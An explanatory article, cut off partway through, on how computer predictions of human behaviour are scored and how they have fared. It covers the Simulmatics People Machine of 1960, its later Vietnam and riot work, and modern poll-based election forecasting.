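# The Track Record of Computer Predictions of Human Behaviour, from Simulmatics to Language Models

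## What counts as a prediction and how it is scored

Computer prediction of human behaviour is the use of data and a computer model to estimate what people will do: how they will vote, what they will buy, whether they will go to war, how they will respond to a message. Firms, governments and university researchers have tried many methods since the late 1950s. The main ones, in rough order of arrival:

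- 1959: The Simulmatics Corporation opens in New York and sorts American voters into types in order to simulate elections.
- 1960s: Economists describe whole national economies with systems of equations.
- 1972: A team at MIT publishes *The Limits to Growth*, which rests on a feedback model of world population, industry and resources.
- 1994: The US government sets up the State Failure Task Force to forecast civil wars and collapses of government.
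- 1996: Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell publish *Growing Artificial Societies*, a study of simulated people who follow simple rules.
- 2008: The website FiveThirtyEight popularises election forecasts that combine many polls.
- 2013: Researchers predict personality and politics from Facebook "likes".
- 2016: The consultancy Cambridge Analytica advertises messages fitted to voters' personalities.
- 2022: Researchers prompt a language model, a program that generates text, to answer surveys as if it were a particular kind of person.
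- 2024: Language models forecast news events in competition with human forecasters.
- 2026: Researchers check the answers of simulated people against experiments on real ones.

Claims for these methods are hard to compare, partly because "prediction" can mean several things. In October 2010 Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, brought together modellers and social scientists to discuss simulations of society for national security. McNamara, Trucano and Gieseler (2011) reported in *Challenges in Computational Social Modeling and Simulation for National Security Decision-Making* that even practitioners disagreed about what "prediction" meant. Modellers rarely specified their predictions well enough for a customer to hold them to account.

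### Hindcasts, advance forecasts and conditional forecasts

An advance forecast is a prediction recorded before anyone knows the outcome. A hindcast is a model's reproduction of events that had already happened when the model was built or tuned. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as a tax cut or a change of campaign slogan.

Hindcasts are easy to run and supply many test cases at once. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a study of how costs fall as industries produce more, describes the procedure as "pretending to be in the past". The study fitted its model to a few years of data, predicted the following years, compared the predictions with the record, and repeated this for every possible period. It also openly assumed that the forecaster knew future production. That was reasonable for comparing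 methods, but a real forecaster would have had to guess production too.

Knowledge of the outcome can also enter a hindcast unnoticed. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took forecasting questions whose answers were already known and used Google's date filter to find pages from before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, because its owner had updated it or a sidebar showed newer headlines. The team then gave a language model 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer. On a scale where zero is perfect, the model scored 0.108 with the leaking pages and 0.242 with clean ones, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering "50 percent" every time. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prevent this kind of leak by letting models read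 only a frozen archive of old Reddit posts, though the answer may still be in a model's training data.

An advance forecast avoids the problem because the answer does not yet exist, but scoring it means waiting for the outcome. A forecaster of US presidential elections gets one national result every four years, and a coin toss picks the winner of a two-candidate race half the time, so one correct call is weak evidence of skill. How far in advance the forecast is made also matters. Researchers who predict how widely a post will spread online sometimes watch it spread for a while first. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, call this "peeking" and point out that it answers a different question from a prediction made before the post appears.

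A good advance forecast doesn't show that a model can predict what would happen if something were changed. A falling barometer is a useful sign of rain, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the rain. Similarly, a model can predict an election well from last month's polls but have no information about the effect of a new advertisement.

A conditional forecast is hard to score if its condition never occurs, because a miss may not be the model's fault and a hit may be luck. From 2021 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected projections from several teams for scenarios that differed in factors such as vaccine uptake or the traits of a new variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, judged that only 31 percent of the scenario-weeks (one scenario in one week) were close enough to reality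 to test the models. In half of the 14 published rounds, a variant that nobody had anticipated made the assumptions out of date. If the models had been sound, projections from the most realistic scenarios should have been the most accurate, but they were in only 24 of 42 comparisons.

When the condition does occur, the forecast can be tested like any other. In December 2021 SAGE, the British government's emergency science advisers, projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 COVID deaths a day in England if restrictions stayed as they were. They stayed, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, whose own worst-case forecast was equivalent to about 295 deaths a day, use the case in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* to criticise SAGE's reliance on one kind of model. But nobody could observe how many people would have died under tighter rules.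 Conditional forecasts that compare two policies always have this problem, because only one of the policies is carried out. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* acknowledges the difficulty.

### Errors, benchmarks and skill

For quantities such as vote shares or prices, a common measure of error is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. If $f_i$ is the forecast for case $i$, $o_i$ the outcome and $N$ the number of cases, then

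$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2}$$

The result is the size of a typical miss, in the units of the forecast. Because the misses are squared, one miss of ten points adds as much to the sum as four misses of five points.

An error of three points may be excellent or useless, depending on how hard the outcome was to predict. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70 percent of the time. A program that located people correctly 70 percent of the time would therefore add nothing to the guess that everyone is at their usual spot. A simple rule of this kind, which a model ought to beat, is a naive benchmark. Other common ones are "no change from last time" and the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the relevant population. The skill score expresses the comparison as a single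 number:

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{model error}}{\text{benchmark error}}$$

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model no better than the benchmark has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The same model can have a positive skill against one benchmark and a negative skill against another. In the weeks that Howerton and colleagues could test, the hub's combined projections of COVID cases had 46 percent less error than a "no change" rule (a skill of 0.46). The same projections had 48 percent more error than forecasts that other modellers had made only four weeks ahead, with more recent data (a skill of −0.48).

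A model can look excellent and still score worse than a naive benchmark, as this invented election shows. The table gives one candidate's percentage of the vote in five equal-sized regions.

| Region | Result | Model | Same as last time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| South | 45 | 51 | 47 |
| East | 49 | 55 | 47 |
| West | 53 | 59 | 55 |
| Centre | 60 | 66 | 58 |

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1. The model's correlation with the results is 1.00, against 0.97 for "same as last time", so the model does better on this measure. But all the model's shares are six points too high. Its RMSE is 6, against 2 for "same as last time", which gives a skill of 1 − 6/2 = −2. (With squared errors the skill would be 1 − 36/4 = −8, so anyone reporting a skill score should say which error it uses.) The model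 predicted that the candidate would carry four regions and win the country with 55 percent, but she carried two and lost with 49 percent. "Same as last time" gives the right winner in all five regions.

*Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, explains that correlation ignores bias, so a forecast with large errors can still correlate well with what happened. This matters for the history of the field because Simulmatics reported its 1960 election simulation as a correlation. The invented model still has some value because it gets the differences between regions exactly right. If earlier elections had shown the same six-point lean, its builders could have subtracted it in advance, but subtracting it after the count would turn the forecast into a hindcast.

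Even with the data and the model fixed, a researcher can choose a flattering measure. Hofman and colleagues took all the Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites, and predicted how widely each post would spread from the past performance of the person who posted it. A researcher could have called the model "extremely accurate" by measuring how well it separated hits from flops on a subset of the posts, but would have reported 60 percent of the variation as unexplained when predicting the size of the spread for all of them. Some of that variation may be impossible to predict, because even the best possible model will score poorly where luck largely decides which posts or songs succeed.

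### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that a candidate wins. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

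Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but announces $p$. The score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

and this is lowest when $p=q$. Exaggerating her confidence can only hurt her, on average, and so can hedging.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.42, so the ten forecasts' skill was about 0.55. Brier's formula counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubles the scores; on the modern scale they are 0.095 and 0.21. The benchmark was demanding because it used the actual frequency of rain, three of the ten occasions, which no forecaster could have known beforehand.

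Brier also compared the stated probabilities in a longer series of 85 forecasts with how often it rained. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. They were poorly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: if $\bar{o}_p$ is the share of events that happened among those given probability $p$, then good calibration means

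$$\bar{o}_p\approx p$$

for every value of $p$ in use. Checking this takes many forecasts, since no single outcome can refute "70 percent". Good calibration is also not enough. A forecaster who announces the base rate every morning will be well calibrated over the years and will never tell anyone which day to carry an umbrella. Low Brier scores can be just as empty when events are rare: a permanent forecast of "no war" scores 0.01 if war comes in one case out of a hundred.

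### Overfitting

Overfitting means adjusting a model so closely to past data that it reproduces accidents of the past as well as any pattern that will last. A formula with six adjustable numbers can generally be made to match six past election results exactly, even if its inputs are rainfall and football scores. Its hindcast error is then zero, but its forecast for the seventh election could be almost anything.

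The standard defence is to hold back some of the data, fit the model to the rest and test it on the part held back. This works only if the researcher does not keep reusing the same test data. If a thousand people guess the winners of ten two-candidate elections by tossing coins, on average about one of them will get all ten right. A researcher who tries a thousand models on one test set and publishes the best can get a good score by luck in much the same way. Hofman and colleagues recommend splitting the data into three sets, one to fit the models, one to choose among them, and one to use only once, for the final score. For stronger claims, they want researchers to publicly register the model, the measure and the predictions beforehand.

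### Totals, groups, individuals and effects

A prediction can be about a total (a candidate's share of the national vote), a group (how rural Catholics will vote), an individual (how one person will vote) or the effect of an intervention (how many votes an advertisement will change). Sellers of predictions often use success at one of these to imply success at another.

A model that predicts individual votes more accurately can still predict the total less accurately. If 52 of 100 people vote for a candidate, and a model wrongly predicts that 20 of her supporters will vote against her and 20 of her opponents will vote for her, it is wrong about 40 people but exactly right about the total. If 90 of 100 people vote for her and a model predicts that all 100 will, it is right about 90 people but overestimates her share by ten percentage points.

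Accuracy about individuals and accuracy about the population can also move in opposite directions with real data. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes tests in which language models answered survey questions as particular people and were gradually given more of each person's profile. At one step, on a question about immigration, a model became more accurate about individuals, but its answers bunched around "quite good", which moved their overall distribution further from the population's. At one step in a task about media, the distribution moved closer to the population's, but accuracy about individuals fell.

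A correct total can hide errors in groups that cancel out. A model that is five points too high among rural voters and five too low among city voters will get the total right if the two groups are the same size, but will get it wrong if their relative turnout changes. A correct total also does not show that the model explains behaviour correctly, because quite different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) traces this problem back to older simulations of societies. Simulated survey answers can also match the human average but vary too little and leave out minority opinions, as in some of the research reviewed in *Bias Cascade* (2026).

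Predicting how much a message changes opinion is different from predicting opinion itself. Suppose people are randomly assigned to see or not see an advertisement for a policy, and 52 percent of those who see it support the policy, compared with 48 percent of those who don't. The treatment effect, which is the average difference between the two groups, is four percentage points. A model that predicts 50 percent for both groups is only two points off on each but misses the effect entirely. A model that predicts 34 and 30 percent gets the effect exactly right, even though it underestimates support in each group by 18 points.

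*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports a test in which researchers simulated experiments whose real effects they already knew. Across countries, the rank correlation between how lifelike the simulated answers were and how accurately they reproduced the real effects was close to zero. Choosing prompts to make the answers more lifelike could make the estimated effects less accurate. A company that shows its simulated voters answering polls like real ones has therefore given customers little reason to think it can pick the advertisement that works.

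## Simulmatics: sorting voters into types

On election night in November 1952, CBS television used a computer, the UNIVAC, to forecast the presidential result from early returns. The machine in the studio was a fake, and the real one, in Philadelphia, correctly forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. Its operators were nervous about being wrong and held the forecast back. The New Atlantis' *Put Not Thy Trust in Nate Silver* treats that evening as the origin of the Simulmatics Corporation because it impressed Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man and Democrat who had wanted Eisenhower to lose.

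UNIVAC worked from votes that people had already cast. Greenfield wanted to use a computer for the harder task of predicting, weeks before an election, what would happen if a candidate changed his position on an issue. He founded Simulmatics in February 1959, making the name from "simulation" and "automatic", and recruited academics to build what he called the People Machine. The leading academic was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, who later described the method in *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies*, a book he wrote with Robert Abelson and Samuel Popkin.

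### How the People Machine worked

Simulmatics worked from old opinion polls. Janda's 1967 review of the field, *Computer applications in political science*, counted some fifty national surveys taken between 1952 and 1958. The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* puts the number of interviews at 100,000, while *Summer Rerun*, a post on the blog Chicago Boyz, puts it at 130,000.

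Pool's team sorted the people interviewed by region, size of community, income, race, religion, sex and party, which produced 480 voter types. A typical description was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". The team also sorted the poll questions into 52 "issue clusters", each on roughly the same matter, such as foreign aid or how the person had voted before. For every type and cluster, the computer stored how many people had answered and how their answers split, giving a table of 480 × 52 = 24,960 cells.

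Many of those polls must have been tiny. If 100,000 interviews had been spread evenly across 480 types, each type would have had about 208 people, and the typical sampling error on an evenly divided question would have been about 3.5 percentage points. A question asked in only one survey in ten would have had about 21 respondents per type and an error of about 11 points. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review that begins with the People Machine, calls this the sparse cell problem and notes that it affects even surveys with many respondents.

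Pooling several years of polls put more respondents in each cell, but it also mixed opinions from 1952 with opinions from 1958. Howard Rosenthal, who had just taken his doctorate at MIT, raised this problem in *Election Simulation* (Rosenthal, 1965), a critique of the project. He observed that the level of the answers had changed over time, although some tests suggested that the types had stayed in roughly the same positions relative to one another.

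The surveys ended two years before the election and contained no useful polling of John F. Kennedy against Richard Nixon, so Pool's team had to write rules to predict how each type of voter would choose between them. Party and religion both inclined Protestant Republicans towards Nixon, so the team assumed they would vote as people of their type had in 1956. Voters whom political scientists called "cross-pressured" were harder to predict. Party drew Protestant Democrats towards Kennedy, but his Catholicism might drive them away. Party drew Catholic Republicans towards Nixon, but religion might draw them to Kennedy. The team had to decide how many people in each of these types would change sides, and each set of decisions gave a different scenario.

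Finally, the team needed results for states, because states choose the president through the electoral college. National polls interviewed too few people in most states to be of direct use. Pool's team therefore estimated how many voters of each type lived in each state and took a weighted average. If $w_{ts}$ is type $t$'s share of the voters in state $s$, and $k_t$ is the share of that type expected to vote for Kennedy, then Kennedy's share of the state is

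$$K_s=\sum_t w_{ts}\,k_t$$

Pollsters now use a more refined version of this weighting under the name post-stratification.

To illustrate the calculation, imagine a state with only three types of voter. Suppose that when religion becomes an open campaign issue, Kennedy loses ten points among Protestant Democrats and gains twenty among Catholics.

| Voter type | Share of the state's voters | Democratic vote in old polls | Kennedy vote if religion is in the open |
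|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protestant Republicans | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| Protestant Democrats | 35% | 80% | 70% |
| Catholics | 30% | 60% | 80% |

From the old polls, Kennedy would get

$$0.35\times10+0.35\times80+0.30\times60=49.5$$

percent and narrowly lose. With religion in the open he would get

$$0.35\times10+0.35\times70+0.30\times80=52$$

percent and win. Now take a second state, with 38 percent Protestant Republicans, 52 percent Protestant Democrats and only 10 percent Catholics. The same rules move Kennedy from 51.4 percent down to 48.2, and he loses a state he would have won. Nobody has polled either state. The whole difference between them comes from the mix of types.

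This was an efficient way to get fifty state forecasts from national polls, but it relied on the strong assumption that a Midwestern Catholic Democrat of a given sex, income and community would behave the same way in Ohio as in Wisconsin. It did not account for the effects of a popular governor, a strike or a well-run local party.

The simulated voters also never spoke to one another, so Pool's team had to build any effect of argument or persuasion into the rules by hand. Other political scientists were already trying to include conversation. Janda describes a simulation of the US House of Representatives by Michael Shapiro and Cleo Cherryholmes. Before voting, members with no strong leaning on a bill "talked" to randomly chosen colleagues, more often to those from their own party, region or committee. The simulation got 85 percent of individual votes right.

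### The religious issue

The Kennedy campaign nearly did not hire Simulmatics. Newton Minow, an adviser to leading Democrats, wrote in a memo that the idea could not work, was immoral and ought to be illegal. The campaign hired the company anyway, and in August 1960 Robert Kennedy, his brother's campaign manager, received its report on religion.

Kennedy had to decide whether to say as little as possible about being a Catholic or to confront the prejudice openly. Pool's team argued that silence would save him few votes, because most of the Protestants who would desert him in a bitter campaign had already done so, while the Catholics and others who would rally to him against bigotry had not yet had a reason to. In these circumstances, they wrote in their report, "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug".

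The blog Chicago Boyz also reports that openly confronting the religious issue would lose Kennedy eleven states with 122 electoral votes and win him six with 132. This count is second-hand and does not appear in the passage the blog quotes from the report. It also fits poorly with the argument that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes the issue could lose him, because speaking openly should not then have lost him eleven more states. The figures would make better sense as a comparison between a campaign embittered by religion and one in which religion played no part.

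On either reading, the margin was far too small for the method to predict reliably. The states said to change hands had 254 of the country's 537 electoral votes, and the net gain was ten. Moving one state the size of New Jersey, which had sixteen, from the gains to the losses would have turned the net gain into a net loss. A small change in the share of Protestant Democrats whom the team expected to defect might have done the same. The qualitative argument was stronger than the count because it relied only on the claim that most of the damage was already done.

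### How well it matched the vote

According to Janda, the results of the simulation in which Kennedy confronted the religious issue directly had a correlation of 0.82 with his actual vote, so the simulated figures could account for about two-thirds of the variation between states (0.82² = 0.67). This was a respectable result for a forecast made without any polls on the two candidates. The team had run the simulation late in the summer, using surveys from 1958 or earlier.

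Later writers have made the result sound better than it was. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) credits Pool's team with predicting the elections "with 82% accuracy", which a reader would naturally take to mean that the team called about four states in five correctly. But the correlation doesn't measure how many states the team called correctly. A forecast can correlate perfectly with the result and still name the wrong winner, as in the invented election of the previous section.

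The comparison also covered only 32 Northern states. It left out eighteen others, including those in the South, where Protestants were most numerous and the religious rules would have been hardest to get right. The 0.82 therefore applies only to the North and cannot support the forecast for any Southern state. Leaving out the South may still have been sensible, since the Democratic Party there was practically a separate institution with its own quarrels over race.

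Rosenthal looked at the root-mean-square error as well as the correlation. He asked whether the results depended on giving Nevada the same weight as New York, and Pool replied by letter that weighting the states by their electoral votes made little difference. Rosenthal also found a bias towards Nixon in the rules. The rule for Protestant Republicans assumed they would behave as they had in 1956, when Eisenhower won in a landslide, so it credited Nixon with some of Eisenhower's personal popularity. This kind of bias could easily have failed to show up in the correlation.

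States that are relatively Democratic in one election are usually relatively Democratic in the next, so the 1956 state results would themselves have correlated with the 1960 results. They are the naive benchmark for the People Machine, and its correlation of 0.82 is evidence for the 480 types and the religious rules only to the extent that it exceeds the correlation for the 1956 results. Rosenthal also had doubts about the types. He cited an alternative called tree analysis, which he had used on French survey data for his doctorate. In this method, a program splits the sample by whichever trait best separates the answers, and keeps splitting until further division no longer helps. A tree avoids dividing people by income on questions where income is irrelevant, so it leaves more respondents in each group.

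The 0.82 comes from one of several sets of calculations that Pool's team ran, the one that became known as the "best fit". The figure is a fair score for an advance forecast if the team picked that scenario before the vote as the likeliest course of the campaign, but only the best of several attempts if they picked it afterwards because it fitted. Janda gives the date of the run but doesn't say when the team made the choice. The scenario was a natural one to compare with the result, though, because its condition more or less came true when Kennedy confronted the issue in public.

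In 1964 the same team applied essentially the same model to the contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. Religion was no longer the main issue, so the researchers changed the equations and the numbers in them. Janda thought this work showed the simulation's value, because programming a computer required the team to state exactly how it thought the campaign was affecting each kind of voter. That benefit is real but modest, because a model whose rules need rewriting for each election is a disciplined way of recording the researchers' judgement. A good result in 1964 would have supported the new rules without testing those used in 1960.

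### Did it help Kennedy win?

The public learned of the People Machine at the end of December 1960, when *Harper's Magazine* published an article by Thomas Morgan. The article suggested that a secret computer had guided Kennedy to his narrow victory. It quoted the Yale political scientist Harold Lasswell, who called the achievement "the A-bomb of the social sciences" and compared it to the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. According to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*, the news met with almost universal condemnation.

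Morgan was a friend of Greenfield's and had edited some of the Simulmatics reports he described, so he was not an independent reporter. Mnookin (2020), in *Before Google and Facebook*, calls the article a publicity stunt and points out that within a few months Morgan had a share in the company and a job as its "information manager". The publicity worked, since corporate clients followed. Both the readers who were horrified by the machine and those who wanted to use it had accepted the company's own estimate of its power.

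Simulmatics claimed to have influenced Kennedy's decisions to take a firm line on civil rights and to be open about his religion. The timing of the second is suggestive, since Kennedy spoke about his faith to a gathering of Protestant ministers in Houston less than three weeks after his brother received the company's report. But the historian Jill Lepore, who worked through the company's papers for her book *If Then* (2020), found that its advice largely repeated what Kennedy's close advisers already believed, so he might have made both decisions without it.

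Pierre Salinger, speaking for the Kennedy campaign, said, "We did not use the machine." According to Chicago Boyz, *The Victory Lab*, a later book about campaign methods, calls this a lie. The statement was misleading, because the candidate's brother had the report. It would be closer to the truth if Salinger meant that the report changed nobody's mind, since no surviving evidence shows that it did. He had good reason to play down the connection, which Greenfield had good reason to play up.

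Kennedy's victory doesn't show whether the advice was good either. He won the national vote by less than two-tenths of a percentage point, so anyone who had helped him at all could claim to have made the difference. Nobody could observe how the same election would have gone if Kennedy had stayed silent. The campaign had paid for a comparison of two strategies, and the 0.82 correlation concerns only one of them.

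Eugene Burdick, a political scientist and novelist whom Greenfield had asked to join the company, turned the idea into a thriller, *The 480* (1964). In it, a faction of Republicans hires a firm named Simulation Enterprises to win the presidency for an engineer with no political experience. One character boasts that the firm can predict how people will react to a situation they have never heard of. The real machine could not do that unaided. It could estimate reactions to Kennedy's religion because pollsters had been asking about Catholics and past votes for years. On a new question, its table would have had no data, and the programmers would have had to supply the answer.

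### The New York Times, Vietnam and the riots

The company's next large public test was the midterm election of November 1962, when *The New York Times* hired it to analyse the results as they came in. The task resembled UNIVAC's more than the People Machine's, and it required fast, reliable organisation on a single night. The newspaper's verdict, which Mnookin quotes from Lepore's book, was "a completely disorganised shambles", and the newspaper and the company parted on bad terms.

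Simulmatics also advised on selling shampoo and dog food, and tried to model Venezuela's economy, hoping to prevent a communist uprising. In 1964 the writer Irving Kristol called it "a struggling little company" that had trouble making ends meet, a remark reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily.

The Vietnam War rescued Simulmatics for a time. Pool was well connected in Washington, and his academic work had helped to inspire Project Camelot, an army scheme to predict uprisings abroad. In 1966 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency hired Simulmatics to study the loyalties of the South Vietnamese, and the agency came to supply 70 percent of the company's revenue. The work involved little computer simulation. Researchers from an office in Saigon interviewed villagers, soldiers and former Vietcong fighters. They showed some interviewees ambiguous pictures and asked for a story about each,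 hoping this psychological test would reveal how a typical villager thought. In two provinces they monitored whole neighbourhoods through a network of villagers who reported what the people around them were thinking.

The interviews were the weak point. The American staff did not speak Vietnamese and relied on local interpreters. According to The New Republic, they told the interpreters almost nothing about the purpose of the research. Villagers had little reason to confide in strangers working for one side in a war. An analyst quoted by Lepore said the models built in Vietnam gave results to the second decimal place, "but we had no idea whether it was true". Conducting more interviews reduces sampling error but does not correct false or evasive answers. The Pentagon closed the project in 1967 amid allegations of negligence and fraud. The research agency wrote that Simulmatics appeared "more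 a sham" and brought discredit on behavioural research in general.

That same summer, riots broke out in many American cities, and Simulmatics proposed to predict them. Its most specific effort was in Rochester, New York, where it issued "an unqualified prediction of violence" for about 11 p.m. on Sunday, July 23. Simulmatics later insisted that the riot had occurred on schedule and that police had been there to contain it. The New Republic found it unclear whether there had been a riot.

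The New Atlantis uses Rochester to argue that a prediction made to prevent an event cannot be refuted, because a quiet night looks the same whether the forecast was false or the police were effective. A single forecast, with the forecaster deciding afterwards what counted as a riot, could show nothing either way, but a longer trial could have tested the method. Simulmatics could have defined a riot beforehand, issued sealed forecasts for many cities and nights, and had the police act on a randomly chosen half of them. If violence then broke out no more often on the forecast nights without extra police than on ordinary nights, the method would have failed.

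The company's other riot study had more influence and involved no forecasting. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had appointed to explain the disorders, paid Simulmatics $221,000 to study how the news media had covered them. Employees sorted television film from fifteen cities into categories, and a computer tallied the results. The employees classed 4.8 percent of the material as showing riots in progress and 75 percent as showing the aftermath. The first figure was low partly because a burning building counted as a riot action only if the film showed somebody setting it alight. The study ignored the soundtrack of the television reports, and it also ignored radio, an important source of news in black neighbourhoods.

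Simulmatics also concluded that coverage had not spread the riots, because it had found that coverage usually peaked the day after a riot began and then declined, however much violence followed. But this compares coverage and violence within one city, so it doesn't test the more worrying possibility that film of a riot in one city would encourage a riot in another. Alvin Spivak, who handled the commission's press relations, later said the Simulmatics staff "didn't know what the hell they were doing". The commission's chapter on the media nevertheless followed Simulmatics's findings closely.

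By then opposition to the war had spread to Pool's university. Students protested against his military contracts, and he stepped down as chairman of his department. Simulmatics ran short of work and went bankrupt in the autumn of 1970.

### Forerunner or flop

Almost everyone had forgotten Simulmatics when Lepore published *If Then*. She presents it as an ancestor of the firms that now collect personal data to predict and influence behaviour, and as "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica", after the consultancy that offered personality-based advertising in 2016. In an admiring review, *History Does Not Compute*, Kramer highlights her description of the company as a "missing link" between mid-twentieth-century behavioural science and Silicon Valley. One piece of evidence for the link is that Stewart Brand, the writer who did much to shape Silicon Valley's idea of itself, was an enthusiast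 for Pool's later books.

Mnookin objects that a company that "failed at almost everything it tried to do" is a weak foundation for this argument. But Lepore reports the failures as fully as anyone. Most of the damning verdicts Mnookin cites against her come from Lepore's own book, which also warns that the company's archive is full of "puffery and nonsense". They disagree mainly about what makes a company a forerunner, rather than about what Simulmatics did.

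Lepore is right to call Simulmatics a forerunner if that means it had the idea early. The company gathered data that people had given for other purposes, divided the public into types, simulated each type's response to a message and sold the results to campaigns, companies and the military. The case that it passed the idea on to others is weaker. The books by Pool that Brand admired were about communications technology and free speech, and a business can come up with the idea of sorting customers without having heard of the People Machine. The company's failure would count against Lepore only if she claimed that such machines were already powerful in 1960. She does not, though her darker passages about machines that manipulate opinion can give that impression.

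Lepore also argues more broadly that human behaviour does not follow laws as falling bodies do, and that belief in predicting it is a kind of religion. Simulmatics is poor evidence for that. It could not conduct a competent interview in Saigon or organise an election night in New York, but a better-run company might have done both without discovering any laws of human nature. When Pool's team made a forecast that could be compared with a result, using polls at least two years old, it got the pattern of the Northern states roughly right.

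## Forecasting elections from polls and past results

Simulmatics forecast the 1960 election without any useful polls of Kennedy against Nixon. Today's forecasters have hundreds of polls of the actual candidates, and much of their work is deciding how far to trust the polls.

### From polls to a probability

A forecaster starts by averaging the polls. If a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters in an evenly divided race, chance alone typically puts a candidate's share off by about 1.6 percentage points. The error in her lead is twice as large, because each point she gains is a point her opponent loses. Averaging ten such polls cuts the typical error in the lead from 3.2 points to 1.0.

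Forecasters also correct for "house effects", the tendency of some polling firms' results to lean towards one party. If a firm shows Democrats two points further ahead than other firms do in the same races and weeks, the forecaster subtracts some or all of the two points. This brings the polls into line with one another but can't remove an error that all the firms share.

Next, the forecaster adds "fundamentals", such as economic growth, the president's popularity and past results. The usual method is a regression, an equation fitted to earlier elections. Overfitting is a constant danger because there are so few elections to use. *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) counts 2018 as only the 19th midterm since the Second World War.

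Fundamentals are most useful early in a campaign, when opinion can still change. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *whats gonna happen between now and november 5*, notes that the polls moved about three points in the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and about nine in 1976. Suppose fundamentals predict 51 percent for a candidate, with a typical error of three points, and August polls show 54 percent, with a typical error of four. A standard rule weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives a combined forecast of 52.1 percent. If the polls still show 54 percent in November, when their typical error has fallen to two points, the same rule gives 53.1 percent.

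Finally, the forecaster simulates the election thousands of times. In each run, the computer draws a random national error and adds it to every state's forecast, then adds errors shared by similar states and a separate error for each state. It then counts the resulting electoral votes. The forecaster gives a candidate who wins 7,200 of 10,000 runs a 72 percent chance of winning the election.

### Estimating opinion in small groups

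Many states and districts have few polls of their own. In 1972 Ronald Weber and three colleagues published a computer simulation of state electorates that handled this problem much as Simulmatics had, by weighting demographic types. Like the People Machine, it needed enough respondents of every type and assumed that people of the same type thought alike in every state.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, relaxes both requirements. Its first step is a regression that predicts opinion from traits such as age, education and state. The estimate for each small group is then a compromise between that prediction and the answers of the group's own members. In simplified form, if a group has $n$ respondents, $\bar{y}$ is their average answer and $m$ is the regression's prediction, the estimate is

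$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{n\,\bar{y}+c\,m}{n+c}$$

The number $c$ comes from the data and is large when groups tend to fall close to their predictions. Suppose $c$ is 100 and the regression predicts 40 percent support for a candidate. If four of a group's five respondents support her, the raw figure is 80 percent but the estimate is 41.9 percent. If another group with the same prediction has 400 respondents and 55 percent support, the estimate is 52 percent, because there is much more evidence that the group is unusual.

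The second step is the weighted average that Simulmatics used, except that each type can now have a different opinion in each state:

$$K_s=\sum_t w_{ts}\,k_{ts}$$

MRP makes good use of small samples but doesn't correct for unrepresentative ones. If the rural voters who answer surveys differ politically from those who refuse, the estimate for rural voters will be wrong in every state.

### Why shared errors matter

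A hypothetical candidate leads the polls by two points in each of ten states and needs to carry at least three of them. In every state the polls are equally likely to overstate or understate her lead by exactly three points, and she loses any state where they overstate it.

| | Average number of states won | Chance of winning at least three | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States miss independently | 5 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
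| All miss in the same direction | 5 | 50% | 50% |

The polls and the size of the misses are the same in both rows. A forecaster who wrongly assumes the misses are independent will call the candidate a near-certain winner when her real chance of winning is 50%. The average error across the ten states is typically about one point if the misses are independent, but always three points if they all go the same way.

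Real forecasts are just as sensitive to a shared polling error. On the morning of the November 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted the forecaster G. Elliott Morris as saying that Democrats would hold 54 of the 100 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in the previous two midterms. If the polls missed as they had in recent presidential years, Democrats would have 50 seats and probably fall short of a majority.

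### The presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024

Polls routinely miss by enough to matter. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, estimates that polls overall have typically missed the lead by about 2.8 points since 1998, in one direction or the other.

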